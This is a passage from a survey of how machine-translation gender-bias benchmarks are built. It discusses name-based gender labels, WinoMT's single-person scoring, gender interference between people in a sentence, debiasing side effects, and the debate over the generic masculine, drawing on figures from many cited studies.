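Some benchmark designers do not count a first name as evidence of gender. Vanmassenhove and Monti (2021) labelled 694 English sentences from TED talks for *gENder-IT*, an English–Italian test set, using the same three tags as ConGA. They tagged Vera as "ambiguous" in "Vera was dead". Their reasons are that naming customs differ between cultures and that a person's pronouns may not match the name. They took the sentences from MuST-SHE, an older test set that often relied on names as clues to gender. In *gENder-IT*, 622 of the 950 tags are "ambiguous".

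The rule has an exception for public figures. If a sentence gives a person's full name and their Wikipedia page uses "he" or "she", the annotators follow Wikipedia, so they label the physicist Werner Heisenberg masculine. Rarrick and colleagues took GATE's exception for well-known people from *gENder-IT*.

The exception relies on knowledge about a person, which can conflict with what the name usually indicates. Using Wikipedia would label Akira Kurosawa and Niki Lauda as men, whereas using the US birth records labelled them as women. Even a famous full name doesn't always determine gender. Saunders and Olsen mention the actor Taylor Lautner, whose wife is also named Taylor Lautner.

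A rule that uses names needs a list of which names go with which gender, and such lists work much better for some languages than for others. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) ran names through two common lookup tools, Genderize.io and Namsor. The tools disagreed on 3.5% of English names and 13.2% of Persian ones, mostly rare, archaic or very new names.

A Chinese name may show that it belongs to a woman when written in characters but not in Latin letters, so the clue can be lost before anyone looks the name up. Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026), in *The Legibility Gap*, tested whether human readers have the same trouble. They recruited 1,500 people in China, South Korea, Italy and Germany to pick scholars for an advertising campaign, and told some of them what percentage of their picks were women. Being told the percentage raised the share who chose a Western woman as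 their last pick from 7.8% to 21.4%, but had no significant effect on the choice of Chinese and Korean women. Even among Chinese and Korean participants, the share choosing a woman from one of those two countries went only from 8.1% to 9.0%.

This is probably because the participants couldn't tell from the English spelling which of those scholars were women. If so, a test of translation from English that scores names by their usual gender would have to either drop a large part of the world's names or score them almost at random.

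### Scoring "Taylor is an engineer"

Saunders and Olsen use the sentence "Taylor is an engineer" to show how poorly defined the task is. A German translation can use the masculine *Ingenieur*, the feminine *Ingenieurin* or a less common inclusive form such as *Ingenieur\*in*. The table compares the first two under different rules.

| Rule | *Taylor ist Ingenieur* | *Taylor ist Ingenieurin* |
|---|---|---|
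| The name's usual gender is the right answer, and Taylor is on the list as a woman's name (Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn) | Error | Correct |
| Only gender that the wording settles counts (Currey and colleagues) | Not scored | Not scored |
| Taylor is ambiguous, and every gendered form counts towards bias (Rescigno and colleagues) | One more masculine form | One more feminine form |
| Changing the name should not change the gender (Saunders and Olsen) | Depends on the output for other names | Depends on the output for other names |

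If a different list of births were used, Taylor could count as a man's name, and the two results in the first row would swap. If the ratio were below three to one, the sentence would be excluded. In GATE, a complete answer needs both translations.

The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of system. In German, the weakest of the three commercial systems in the 2022 test chose the right gender for 99% of men's first names and 58% of women's. Its gender gap is 41 points if the name decides, but there is no gap to measure if only the wording counts, because none of the sentences qualify. Under the third rule, its bias would be the split between masculine and feminine translations, which is about 70% to 30% if all its mistakes were nouns of the opposite gender.

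The last rule comes from a test that Saunders and Olsen propose, which would change the name and check that the gender of the translation doesn't follow the name's associations. This reverses the standard of Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn. A system that makes every woman's name feminine and every man's name masculine gets full marks by their standard but would get the worst possible score on the proposed test. The model that made every first name masculine would pass, so stability alone is a poor goal. Saunders and Olsen also suggest a second test that would penalise gendered words with no basis in the source, which the all-masculine model would fail.

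They would prefer systems to offer several translations or let the user choose, which has become more practical. Měchura, in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), reports that Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have all introduced features that rewrite translations in another gender. A user who knows Taylor can then pick the right form. But when nobody checks the translation before it goes out, the system still has to choose. In that case, the argument for using the name as evidence of gender seems strong for Gloria and weak for Taylor, and a benchmark that treats all names alike will be wrong about one of them.

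### Why swapping a name changes more than gender

Names cause a separate problem in contrastive pairs, even when a pronoun makes the gender clear, because replacing a man's name with a woman's changes more than gender. An and colleagues list three other properties of names that earlier research has shown to affect language models: how common the name is, how many tokens the model splits it into, and whether it is associated with a famous person. The name's spelling and cultural origin can also affect translation.

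The effect of a name's spelling is the easiest to demonstrate. In an example from Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn, an English sentence mentions the footballer Yevgeny Konoplyanka. The German reference spells the name *Jewgeni Konopljanka*, but the system kept the English spelling. The same mismatch can be shown with an invented pair, "Yevgeny is a teacher" and "Anna is a teacher", whose references are *Jewgeni ist Lehrer.* and *Anna ist Lehrerin.* A system that writes *Yevgeny ist Lehrer.* and *Anna ist Lehrerin.* gets both genders right. The first output needs one substitution in a reference of four words, counting the full stop, so its TER is 25%, while the second has a TER of 0%. The result is a quality gap of 25 points in favour of women, caused entirely by the German spelling of a Slavic name.

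How common a name is also affects gender accuracy. Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn retrained their English–German model while continually replacing the names in its training text with random names of the same gender, so that rare names appeared about as often as common ones. Accuracy for women's full names rose from 51% to 79%, while accuracy for men's fell from 96% to 93%. BLEU hardly changed. They added no new sentences about women, so a good part of the original gap came from particular women's names being rare in the training text. A test with more common names would probably have found a smaller gap.

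How a designer samples names also matters. In a century of Israeli population records that Gautam and colleagues cite, first names with more than 100 bearers covered 91% of the people but less than 3% of the names. Drawing at random from a list of all names would therefore select mostly rare names, while drawing people at random from the population would select mostly common ones.

Rare names are also more likely to be split up, because translation models process text as a sequence of word pieces. A common name like Anna may be a single piece, while a rare one may become three or four fragments that appeared in the training data mostly as parts of other words. If the women's names in a test are rarer or longer than the men's, the feminine sentences are harder to translate for reasons unrelated to gender.

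A name's fame and other associations can affect the translation of words that have no gender. Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn translated 30 short English sentences into Chinese, each with a word that can have a flattering or an unflattering translation. With the names of 140 celebrities, one commercial system's share of positive translations ranged from 47% for the least favoured name to 67% for the most favoured, but the averages for women and men were similar. (The list of men includes Emily Dickinson, but one name out of 70 can't have made much difference.) When the same system translated "[PERSON] is slack", it described Alice as "lazy" and James as "leisurely", but the similar averages suggest that sexism isn't the reason. A test with a single pair of names could thus find a clear preference for either gender, depending on the pair.

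Names that differ in gender often differ in cultural origin too, as do Isabella and Ali, the pair in the Indonesian item from Translate-with-Care. In *A Rose by Any Other Name would not Smell as Sweet*, Sandoval, Zhao and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that systems translate names associated with US racial and ethnic minorities, and the words around them, less well. If they are right, a benchmark with mostly English names for men and more varied names for women would record the difference in translation quality as gender bias.

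The choice of names doesn't always affect the conclusion. *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages* (2022) replaced the English names in a bias test, which had been transliterated into Japanese and Russian, with popular Japanese and Russian names. The direction of the measured bias stayed the same in both languages. This is more reassuring about which gender a model favours than about the size of the gap, which most translation benchmarks report.

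A test can avoid these side effects by keeping the name and changing only the pronoun. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models as hiring managers, ran one experiment with popular men's and women's names and another with 25 gender-neutral names, each followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) added a similar test, with a character called Alex Wilson, because its main comparison had changed names and pronouns together. A translation benchmark could compare "Alex, our engineer, introduced herself" with "Alex, our engineer, introduced himself", and any difference between the two translations would have to come from the pronoun.

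Such a pair doesn't test how a system responds to names, which would require many names of each gender, matched for frequency, length and origin. Neutral names can also distort the results. In the experiments by An and colleagues, occupations had more influence on ambiguous names, so a system may be more likely to translate "Alex the engineer" as a man than "Maria the engineer". A benchmark that relies on neutral names could therefore show more stereotyping than the system's users would see.

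## Sentences with several people

A pronoun is stronger evidence of gender than a first name, but in a sentence about two people, a system also has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. WinoMT, which researchers still use widely, consists of sentences about two people but scores the gender of only one person in each. A system can therefore score very well even if it bases the other person's gender on a word unrelated to that person.

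### How WinoMT scores a translation

Stanovsky and colleagues took WinoMT's 3,888 sentences from Winogender and WinoBias, two English test sets for coreference resolution, the task of working out what a pronoun refers to. A typical sentence mentions two people by occupation and has one pronoun, which refers to one of them. That person is a man in 1,826 sentences, a woman in 1,822 and of neutral gender in 240. Stereotypical combinations of gender and occupation, such as a female nurse, are as common as non-stereotypical ones, such as a female doctor.

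There are no reference translations, so the scoring takes three steps. The system first translates all the sentences. An alignment program, fast_align, then matches the English words to words in the translations, for example "the doctor" to *el doctor*. Finally, software that analyses the grammar of the target language identifies the gender of the matched words, and the translation counts as correct if that gender is the same as the pronoun's.

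Either of the last two steps can go wrong. In Hebrew, for instance, the words for a male and a female baker look the same without vowel marks. Native speakers checked 100 translations for each system and language. They agreed with the automatic result 87% of the time on average, and with each other 90% of the time.

Besides accuracy, WinoMT has two gap measures. ΔG is the score for men minus the score for women, and ΔS is the score for stereotypical sentences minus the score for non-stereotypical ones. Both use F1, so translating a woman as a man lowers the score for men as well as the score for women. A system that always writes the masculine has a ΔG of about 64 points. Some later papers use ΔG for the difference in accuracy, which would be 100 points for this system.

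In 2019, Google Translate's accuracy for Spanish was 53.1%, with a ΔG of 23.4 and a ΔS of 21.3. Microsoft's German translations had a ΔG of zero and an accuracy of 74.1%, the highest in the study, but their ΔS was 30.2. The system did equally well on men and women overall because stereotyping led to errors for both.

### Full marks for the wrong reason

In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", WinoMT scores only the gender given to the doctor. A system that gave everyone in the sentence the pronoun's gender would write *la doctora* and *la enfermera* here, and *el doctor* and *el enfermero* if the pronoun were "him". On sentences like this, it would have 100% accuracy and zero for both gaps without working out whom the pronoun refers to.

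Neither translation is wrong on its own, because the English does not specify the nurse's gender. The fault is visible only when the two are compared. The nurse changes from a woman to a man, even though only the part about the doctor changed in the English. This is gender interference, in which one person's gender alters the form chosen for another.

The table compares this system with three others. All four make doctors masculine and nurses feminine unless something in the sentence changes that.

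| What the system does | "... to help her" | "... to help him" | WinoMT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links the pronoun to the doctor | *la doctora*, *la enfermera* | *el doctor*, *la enfermera* | 2 of 2 |
| Links the pronoun to the nurse | *el doctor*, *la enfermera* | *el doctor*, *el enfermero* | 1 of 2 |
| Gives both people the pronoun's gender | *la doctora*, *la enfermera* | *el doctor*, *el enfermero* | 2 of 2 |
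| Ignores the pronoun | *el doctor*, *la enfermera* | *el doctor*, *la enfermera* | 1 of 2 |

WinoMT gives the same score to a system that links the pronoun to the right person and one that applies the pronoun's gender to everyone in the sentence. It also can't distinguish a system that links the pronoun to the wrong person from one that ignores the pronoun. Telling all four apart requires checking the gendered forms used for both the doctor and the nurse in both versions of the sentence.

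The same problem affects an experiment in which Stanovsky and colleagues tested whether one stereotype could cancel another. They added "pretty" before the scored person if she was a woman and "handsome" if he was a man. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. Nobody scored the other person in the sentence, so part of the rise could have come from translations in which "pretty" made the nurse feminine as well as the doctor.

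### Scoring the other person

*Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (Saunders, Sallis and Byrne, 2020) adds a second set of labels to WinoMT for scoring the other person in each sentence. Its L2 score is the share of translations in which that person's gender matches the pronoun. If a system always writes gendered forms and the pronoun has no effect on the other person, L2 should be about 50%, because masculine and feminine pronouns are about equally common.

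The team added tags, which are special symbols, to the English text to see what happens when a system is told which gender to use. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", a feminine tag follows "developer". The tag is always on the right person, so the system doesn't have to work out who "she" is.

Systems have to learn what a tag means, so the team briefly trained existing English–German and English–Spanish systems further on a few hundred artificial sentences such as "the trainer finished his work". They tried five versions of these sentences. The table gives the resulting accuracy on the scored person and the change in L2 from the original system, in percentage points.

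| Training sentences | German accuracy | German L2 change | Spanish accuracy | Spanish L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 60.1% | – | 49.6% | – |
| One person, pronoun, no tag | 82.3% | +27.4 | 66.3% | +29.7 |
| One person, pronoun and tag | 81.7% | +26.6 | 69.0% | +26.4 |
| One person, tag but no pronoun | 84.1% | +24.2 | 70.9% | +13.2 |
| Two people with different tags | 77.4% | +1.1 | 80.6% | +0.3 |
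| Bare lists of two tagged people | 80.6% | +2.0 | 83.1% | +8.7 |

In German, the system that uses the tag without a pronoun is the most accurate. It gets 84.1% of the scored people right, but it also gives the other person the pronoun's gender far more often than before. Training on two people with different tags nearly eliminates this side effect but lowers German accuracy by almost seven points. In Spanish, it gives higher accuracy than any of the training sets with one person.

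Rewording can't explain the changes, because the team allowed each new system to change only the gender forms in the original system's translation. The pronoun can't explain all of them either. When the team removed the tags from the test sentences, L2 rose by 9.2 points instead of 24.2 for the German system trained on tags without pronouns, so the other 15 points must come from a tag attached to somebody else.

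After training on sentences with one person and a pronoun, with or without tags, the systems matched the pronoun's gender more often for the unscored person than for the scored one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that word order explains this. The unscored person comes first in about two-thirds of WinoMT sentences, and a system trained on sentences with a single person may learn to change the gender of the first person mentioned.

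### A debiasing method that spreads gender

Interference can also come from a method meant to reduce bias. *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2023) proposed GACL, which changes how a model represents the English sentence before translating it.

GACL's training data consist of English sentences with gendered words and their translations. The team discarded every sentence that had both male and female words, and kept equal numbers of male and female sentences from the rest, 172,862 in all. A translation model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. GACL averages these into one vector per sentence. It then adjusts the model so that sentences of the same gender get similar vectors and sentences of different genders get dissimilar ones. Each sentence has exactly one gender, so no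 training example contains a man and a woman who need different treatment.

On WinoMT, GACL raised the accuracy of SMaLL-100, a compact multilingual model, from 46.3% to 67.4%, averaged over ten languages. An appendix also reports results for the unscored person, using the labels from Saunders and colleagues. The rate at which that person's gender matched the pronoun rose even more, from 48.6% to 72.7%. Since "he" and "she" are about equally common, 72.7% means that the unscored person was translated as feminine at least 45 percentage points more often in sentences with "she" than in sentences with "he".

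Lee and colleagues point out that their method does not account for people of unspecified gender. Their development process would not have revealed the problem, because they decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on MT-GenEval. Its contrastive pairs never mix genders, so a model that gives everyone the same gender loses no accuracy on them.

In 2024, the same research group studied interference directly, mainly with large language models. They told the model in ordinary English which gender each person in the sentence should have before asking for a translation. This worked well on MuST-SHE, the test set of TED talks, where average gender accuracy was as high as 95.4%.

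Sentences with two people were harder. The group used GATE sentences in which neither person's gender is clear from the English, so it could request any combination of genders. Accuracy was up to 24.2 points lower when the two requested genders differed than when they matched. The model was told which gender to use for each person and had no pronoun to misread, so neither missing information nor a misread pronoun explains the drop.

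An ordinary masculine bias could explain a little of the 24-point difference between same-gender and mixed requests if a sentence counts as correct only when both people have the requested gender. Suppose a model gets 95% of requested masculine forms right and 75% of feminine ones, with independent errors. It would get both people right in about 73% of same-gender requests and 71% of mixed ones, a difference of two points. A difference of 24 points would require a gap of about 70 points between masculine and feminine forms.

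The group also tested GACL on WinoMT, translating into Spanish. The method raised accuracy on the scored person from 72.0% to 91.2%. Accuracy on the other person, for whom the group set the opposite gender as the target, fell from 34.0% to 3.0%.

This type of translation model takes no instructions, so the 3.0% can't reflect a failure to follow them. In the doctor example, it means the model almost never gives the nurse the opposite gender to the pronoun. Before GACL, it did so about a third of the time. If GACL had only taught the model to link "her" to the doctor, the nurse's form should not have changed.

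The model also cannot have moved the pronoun from one person to the other, because then the doctor's gender would be wrong. If both figures cover the same sentences, in at least 88% of them the scored person has the pronoun's gender and the other person does not have the opposite gender. The simplest explanation is that the pronoun's gender spread across the sentence, as expected from a method that gives each sentence a single gender.

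### Misread and uncertain pronouns

Some errors in sentences with two people come from linking the pronoun to the wrong person. *WinoPron* (2024), a revised version of Winogender, measures such errors in English, without translation. SpanBERT-base, an older language model, linked 95.1% of pronouns correctly in sentences with one person but only 61.1% in sentences with two. Guessing would get 50% right in the two-person sentences. FLAN-T5 XXL, the largest model tested, scored higher with two people (88.3%) than with one (83.1%).

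FLAN-T5 XXL's accuracy depended more on a pronoun's grammatical role than on its gender. In the sentences with two people, the model was right for 96.3% of subject pronouns like "she" but only 78.6% of object pronouns like the "her" in "help her". Over all forms of each pronoun, it was right for 89.7% of cases with "he" and 89.5% with "she". A translation test could therefore show a gender gap because its sentences about women have more object pronouns than its sentences about men.

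A system can also get the scored person's gender wrong by linking the pronoun to nobody, rather than to the wrong person. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen." Google Translate correctly translated "she" into Spanish as *ella*, but it made both the janitor and the baker (*el panadero*) male, so the pronoun had no woman to refer to. When the English had "the pretty baker" instead, the baker became *la panadera*.

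Other pronouns don't have to refer to anyone in the sentence. Even in the doctor example, "her" could refer to a woman the sentence doesn't mention. This is a small problem in the two test sets behind WinoMT, where human readers agreed on the intended answer in roughly 95% of cases. It is larger in tests that include such pronouns on purpose, as Zahraei and Emami do with sentences about a daughter and a son, "one" of whom is happy. A masculine pronoun in the translation of such a sentence could reveal a bias, but it can't be a misreading, because the original doesn't say which of the two is happy.

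### Two speakers in a dialogue

In dialogue, one speaker's gender can make a system choose the opposite gender for the other speaker. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2024), in *WMT24 Test Suite*, tested this with short exchanges to be translated into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic, in which adjectives show gender. They did so for the 2024 edition of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems.

In one template, a man smiles and says "I think you're" followed by an adjective such as "courageous". The narrator laughs and answers "No, I'm" followed by another adjective. Both adjectives describe the narrator, whose gender is unknown, so either could be masculine or feminine, and the man's gender should not affect them. The researchers compared exchanges like this one with those in which the other speaker is a woman.

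| System and target language | Feminine adjectives for the narrator, other speaker a man | Feminine adjectives for the narrator, other speaker a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Spanish | 42% | 7% |
| Command R+, Spanish | 76% | 43% |
| GPT-4, Czech | 50% | 3% |
| IKUN, Spanish | 26% | 73% |
| NVIDIA-NeMo, Czech | 3% | 64% |

Claude 3.5, Command R+ and GPT-4 tended to treat the two speakers as a man and a woman, while IKUN and NVIDIA-NeMo tended to give them the same gender. In Spanish, Command R+ would look biased towards the feminine in a test where the other speaker was always a man, and slightly biased towards the masculine if the other speaker was always a woman.

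These assumptions also cause errors when the text gives both genders. In Spanish, Command R+ got 99.1% of the adjectives right for a man and a woman, but only 79.7% for two men or two women. ONLINE-G, an anonymous online system, did worse on mixed pairs (62.5%) than on same-gender pairs (82.7%). Which pairs a system handles better can also depend on the target language. Another online system, ONLINE-A, scored 16 points higher on same-gender pairs than on mixed pairs in Spanish, but 36 points lower in Czech.

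Dawkins and colleagues trace many of these errors to adjectives that come before the text introduces the person they describe. If a man says "I think you're courageous", the listener's gender may become clear only in the next sentence, "He laughed back." Systems often produced a form that fitted an assumption about the pair and then repeated the mistake in later adjectives about the same person, so one wrong gender could count as several errors.

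The wording may contribute too. When both speakers are men, "The man smiled" and "He laughed back" could at first seem to describe the same man, which would leave the listener's gender unclear. This ambiguity might exaggerate the errors of systems biased toward pairing a man with a woman, but it can't explain why other systems do better on same-gender pairs.

Stereotypes have a separate effect in these dialogues. In one sentence, a "chaste secretary" says "I think I'm" followed by an adjective, and the text continues "he said to the handsome analyst". GPT-4's Spanish adjectives were right 99% of the time when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 53% of the time when it didn't. The description of the secretary is the likely cause of the gap, rather than confusion between the two people, because "he" is hard to read as the analyst here.

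### Newer systems

The direct measurements of interference are on models from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more indirect. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) gives an example from speech translation, where a system could use the speaker's voice as a gender cue. A man talks about "the woman who wanted to know me as an adult", and the Spanish translation makes "adult" feminine. The paper suggests that "woman" and the later "she" may have influenced the choice. This looks like interference in a sentence that wasn't written as a test, but it is a single case.

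Translation systems still make errors on the person whose gender WinoMT scores. Manna and colleagues report that in September 2025 ChatGPT used the feminine *la governante* for a housekeeper who is "he" in the English, and the masculine *il contadino* for a farmer who is "she".

Manna and colleagues still score only one person per sentence in their own WinoMT experiments, published in 2026. They compared two versions of Tower, a language model adapted for translation, on English–Italian. The version trained to follow instructions gave the correct gender for 52.0% of the women, against 22.6% for the version without that training, but its accuracy for men was lower, at 72.9% against 78.4%. The instruction-trained version may have learned to link pronouns to the right people, or it may use feminine forms for everybody more often when the sentence contains "she". Manna and colleagues also use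 a stricter score, which requires the right form with both "he" and "she", but a system that gives both people the pronoun's gender would also pass.

The people-counting test in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* included newer models, such as Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (22 billion). The results suggest that translations still lose links between pronouns and people, but they don't show which gender is affected. Murillo and colleagues included GPT-5 in their FLORES+Gender tests, but their results for sentences with several people measure overall translation quality, not whether each person has the right gender.

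### What a benchmark can do about it

A benchmark can avoid the problem by having only one person per sentence, as SimpleGEN does. A wrong form then can't come from somebody else's gender, so the result is easy to interpret. But such a test can't detect interference, and using it to choose between systems could favour those that most often apply one person's gender to others. MT-GenEval has the same drawback even when a sentence mentions several people, because everybody in each sentence of a contrastive pair must have the same gender. In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the training sentences with only one person produced most of the side effects.

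Scoring each person separately is more informative, and the labels in GATE and those of Rescigno and colleagues make this possible. WinoMT needs only a second set of labels. A designer can check that the nurse's form stays the same when "her" becomes "him", without deciding which gender is correct for the nurse. The doctor's form must be compared too, because the nurse's form also changes when a system links the pronoun to the wrong person.

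Sentences with two people are harder to score automatically because the software has to find and analyse both people and can make an error on each. If the software can't identify the nurse's gender, the result looks like a mismatch whatever the pronoun is, which can make interference seem weaker than it is.

A third option is to use equal numbers of sentences with mixed-gender and same-gender pairs. In the WMT24 results for Spanish, ONLINE-G beats Command R+ by 3 points on same-gender pairs, but Command R+ leads by almost 37 on mixed-gender pairs. With equal numbers of both, Command R+ leads by about 17 points, but any other mix would change that average.

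Balancing a test set can also hide the error it is meant to control for. Suppose the engineers of each gender in the test sentences have equal numbers of brothers and sisters. A system that takes an engineer's gender from "brother" or "sister" will get half the men and half the women right, so its gender gap is zero. Reporting accuracy separately for same-gender and mixed pairs reveals the error, because the system gets every same-gender pair right and every mixed pair wrong.

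## Whether the unmarked masculine is a convention or a bias

The Spanish phrase *las investigadoras* always refers to women, while *los investigadores* can mean either male researchers or researchers of any gender. Murillo and colleagues use these phrases to illustrate how a generic masculine differs from its feminine counterpart. A contrastive pair built on them, like one built on *los vecinos* and *las vecinas*, can differ in meaning as well as gender. A system that translates "the researchers" as *los investigadores* may have followed a rule of Spanish grammar or shown a bias towards men, and the output is the same in both cases.

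### What a masculine form can mean

Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet (2023), in *Neutral is not fair enough*, give a French sentence that uses the masculine first for students of any gender and then only for men: *J'ai trente-quatre étudiants en cours, dont seulement sept sont des étudiants.* The speaker has 34 students, of whom only seven are men. French speakers find the sentence hard because *étudiants* changes meaning halfway through.

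The wider sense covers several situations, which affect a contrastive pair differently. In a mixed group, the masculine includes the women in the group. *Mis padres* normally means "my parents", but *mis madres* means "my mothers", so changing the gender changes who the sentence refers to. According to Rarrick and colleagues, the traditional rule in Spanish, French and Italian is that a group takes the masculine if it includes even one man.

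Other sentences are about people in general. In FLORES+Gender, the Spanish for "Parisians have a reputation for being self-centred, rude and conceited" uses the masculine *los parisinos*. The feminine *las parisinas* would limit the claim to women. Singular nouns can be general too. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* quotes a Dutch headline about how much a student costs and how much "he" generates, above an article about students of any gender. GATE includes the sentence "Where can I find a good doctor?", and a Spanish translation with *una buena médica* would specify a woman.

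The masculine can also stand for a particular person whose gender the writer doesn't know. In another Spanish sentence from FLORES+Gender, the driver who hit a photographer is unlikely to face charges. *El conductor* could be a man or a driver nobody has identified. Changing it to *la conductora* makes the driver a woman without changing the rest of the claim, so a contrastive pair works much better here than with parents or Parisians.

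Murillo and colleagues describe all their pairs as semantically equivalent, which is reasonable for the driver example but not for the Parisians example. Some of the systems they tested did relatively better on the masculine versions of sentences with an unmarked masculine, and the change in meaning could explain part of that effect.

### The case for a convention

Standard Spanish, French and Italian prescribe the masculine when the speaker doesn't know a person's gender or when a group includes at least one man. A translator who writes *los ciudadanos* for "the citizens" is therefore following the norm, since *las ciudadanas* would exclude the men. A test that counts *los ciudadanos* as a gender error would also fault many professional translators, including the European Parliament's.

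The alternatives are also controversial. In German, writers can use *PolitikerInnen*, with a capital I in the middle of the word, or *Politiker\*innen*, with a "gender star" that is meant to include non-binary people as well. The Council for German Orthography considers the capital I a departure from the spelling norm, though not a mistake as such. Critics say the star makes texts harder to read. A system that used either form without being asked would annoy some users.

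Accepting the convention doesn't excuse every masculine translation. If *der Polizist* can refer to any police officer, "policeman" adds information that isn't in the German. INES, the German–English test by Savoldi and colleagues, depends on this argument. They checked translations from 13 systems by hand and judged 77% of GPT-4's assessable translations inclusive, compared with 44% to 60% for the other systems. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, because its predecessor GPT-3.5 wrote the first drafts of the German sentences.

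These scores also depend on what counts as inclusive. The first automatic score compared two listed terms, such as "business person" and "businessman", and gave no credit for outputs with neither, such as "entrepreneur". It rated a system called AIRC as inclusive 38% of the time, compared with 59% in the manual check. A second score counted everything except the listed masculine term as inclusive and gave AIRC 67%, partly because it counted mistranslations as inclusive.

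Some of the terms that INES penalises, such as "mankind" and "freshman", are unmarked masculines in English. Someone who defends the convention could accept them without contradicting themselves, so "policeman" is the stronger example.

### What readers picture

The main argument against the convention is that readers don't take the masculine as neutral. *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2008) tested this in French, German and English. In one item, participants read that some social workers were walking through a station. The next sentence said that several of the women, or several of the men, weren't wearing coats, and they had to decide whether it was a sensible continuation. The French and German versions used masculine plurals for the groups.

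*Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, a later study, reports that French and German readers in the experiment accepted continuations about men more often and more quickly than those about women. Stereotypes alone can't explain this difference, because The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that continuations about women slowed readers down even when the group was stereotypically female, such as beauticians or dressmakers.

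*Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of the size of the effect because it repeated a 2001 study of only 90 participants on a much larger scale. The researchers recruited through 12 research groups and analysed answers from 2,697 German speakers, who believed they were taking a survey on media use and celebrities. Participants had to name three politicians, three singers and so on. The researchers randomly varied the wording of the request and counted the women named.

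The original study covered four categories, with 12 names in all. In those categories, participants named an average of 2.5 women when the request used the masculine, 3.6 when it mentioned both genders and 5.5 when it used the capital I. The next table compares all five wordings over six categories, adjusted for the participants' gender.

| Wording | Example | Women named, relative to the masculine |
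|---|---|---|
| Masculine | *Politiker* | 1.0 |
| Neutral | "persons in the domain of politics" | 1.2 |
| Both genders | *Politikerinnen und Politiker* | 1.4 |
| Gender star | *Politiker\*innen* | 1.6 |
| Capital I | *PolitikerInnen* | 2.0 |

The fairest test of whether the masculine makes people overlook women is the comparison with neutral wording, which led participants to name 19% more women. The other forms mention women explicitly, so they may do more than remove a bias. Results for the capital I are especially hard to interpret. *PolitikerInnen* differs from the feminine plural *Politikerinnen* only in that capital letter, so some participants may have thought they were being asked for women only. Male participants named an average of 0.74 female athletes out of a possible three with the capital I, but 0.26 when the request mentioned both genders.

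Defenders of the convention can point out that the masculine made the imbalance worse but was not its main cause, since most of the imbalance remained with neutral wording. Participants judged male and female singers to be about equally present in the media. Yet when asked with neutral wording to name three singers, female participants named only 1.22 women on average, and male participants 0.79. With the masculine, these averages fell to 0.98 and 0.69.

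The French evidence is less consistent. Spinelli and colleagues used 22 nouns that show no gender, even in the article, as in *l'élève* ("the pupil"). Students had rated these nouns as roughly balanced between women and men. Another 47 students read a sentence, such as one about a pupil starting to revise, and judged whether a sentence beginning with *il* ("he") or *elle* ("she") could follow. The neutral nouns did not fully remove the preference for men. In a second experiment, forms that show both genders, such as *un·e*, produced more balanced responses.

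That result could overstate how often readers pictured a boy. *Il* can be an unmarked masculine, so readers could accept it for a pupil of unknown gender without picturing a boy.

In an earlier study that Spinelli and colleagues review, Richy and Burnett found that people rated *le journaliste* as far more masculine than *la journaliste*. When an adjective hid the gender of the article, as in *l'imperturbable journaliste* ("the unflappable journalist"), the rating was close to balanced, at 46%, so neutral wording removed nearly all of the bias in this case.

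Some experiments also found no effect, and *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men* cites two of them. *The processing of the Dutch masculine generic zijn ‘his’ across stereotype contexts* adds that most experiments on masculine nouns vary stereotypes and grammar together, and a stereotype alone can make readers picture a man. Most of the studies described here are on German or French, but *Resolving conflicts during sentence processing in L1 and L2* lists Spanish among the languages in which readers are slower to accept a reference to women after a generic masculine, or find it less plausible.

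The two positions are compatible because one is about what the grammar allows and the other is about what readers imagine. *Los investigadores* can be a correct translation of "the researchers" and still lead readers to picture too many men. A benchmark of translation errors should therefore accept it, but there is good reason to count it when measuring how visible women are in translated text. A score that combines the two measurements is hard to interpret.

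### How the choice changes the scores

Rarrick and colleagues accept that the masculine is standard, but they asked their linguists to write a feminine alternative for most generic sentences because the masculine can bring men to mind. Users with a stricter view can leave out the sentences tagged as generic. The Italian examples include 229 of these, about a tenth of the total.

A separate test shows how much such a choice can matter. The team translated 200 English sentences from GATE into Spanish with Microsoft's production system, ran their rewriter on the output and compared the results with those of an online system that also offers alternatives. Annotators then marked the sentences in which the speaker would probably know the person's gender, which makes a generic masculine less likely. For instance, someone who says "My best friend is a nurse" presumably knows whether the friend is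 a woman.

On all 200 sentences, Microsoft's system had a recall of 0.41, meaning it supplied correct alternatives in 41% of the cases that called for them. The online system's recall was 0.14. On the marked sentences alone, recall rose to 0.50 for Microsoft's system and 0.21 for the online system. A user who thinks the feminine alternatives to generic sentences are unnecessary, or even wrong, would therefore consider both systems better than the full results suggest.

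The increase doesn't prove that the systems left sentences in the masculine because the sentences were generic. Generic sentences may be harder to rewrite, for example because they have more plurals or more words that must change. The figures are also imprecise because they are based on 200 sentences at most.

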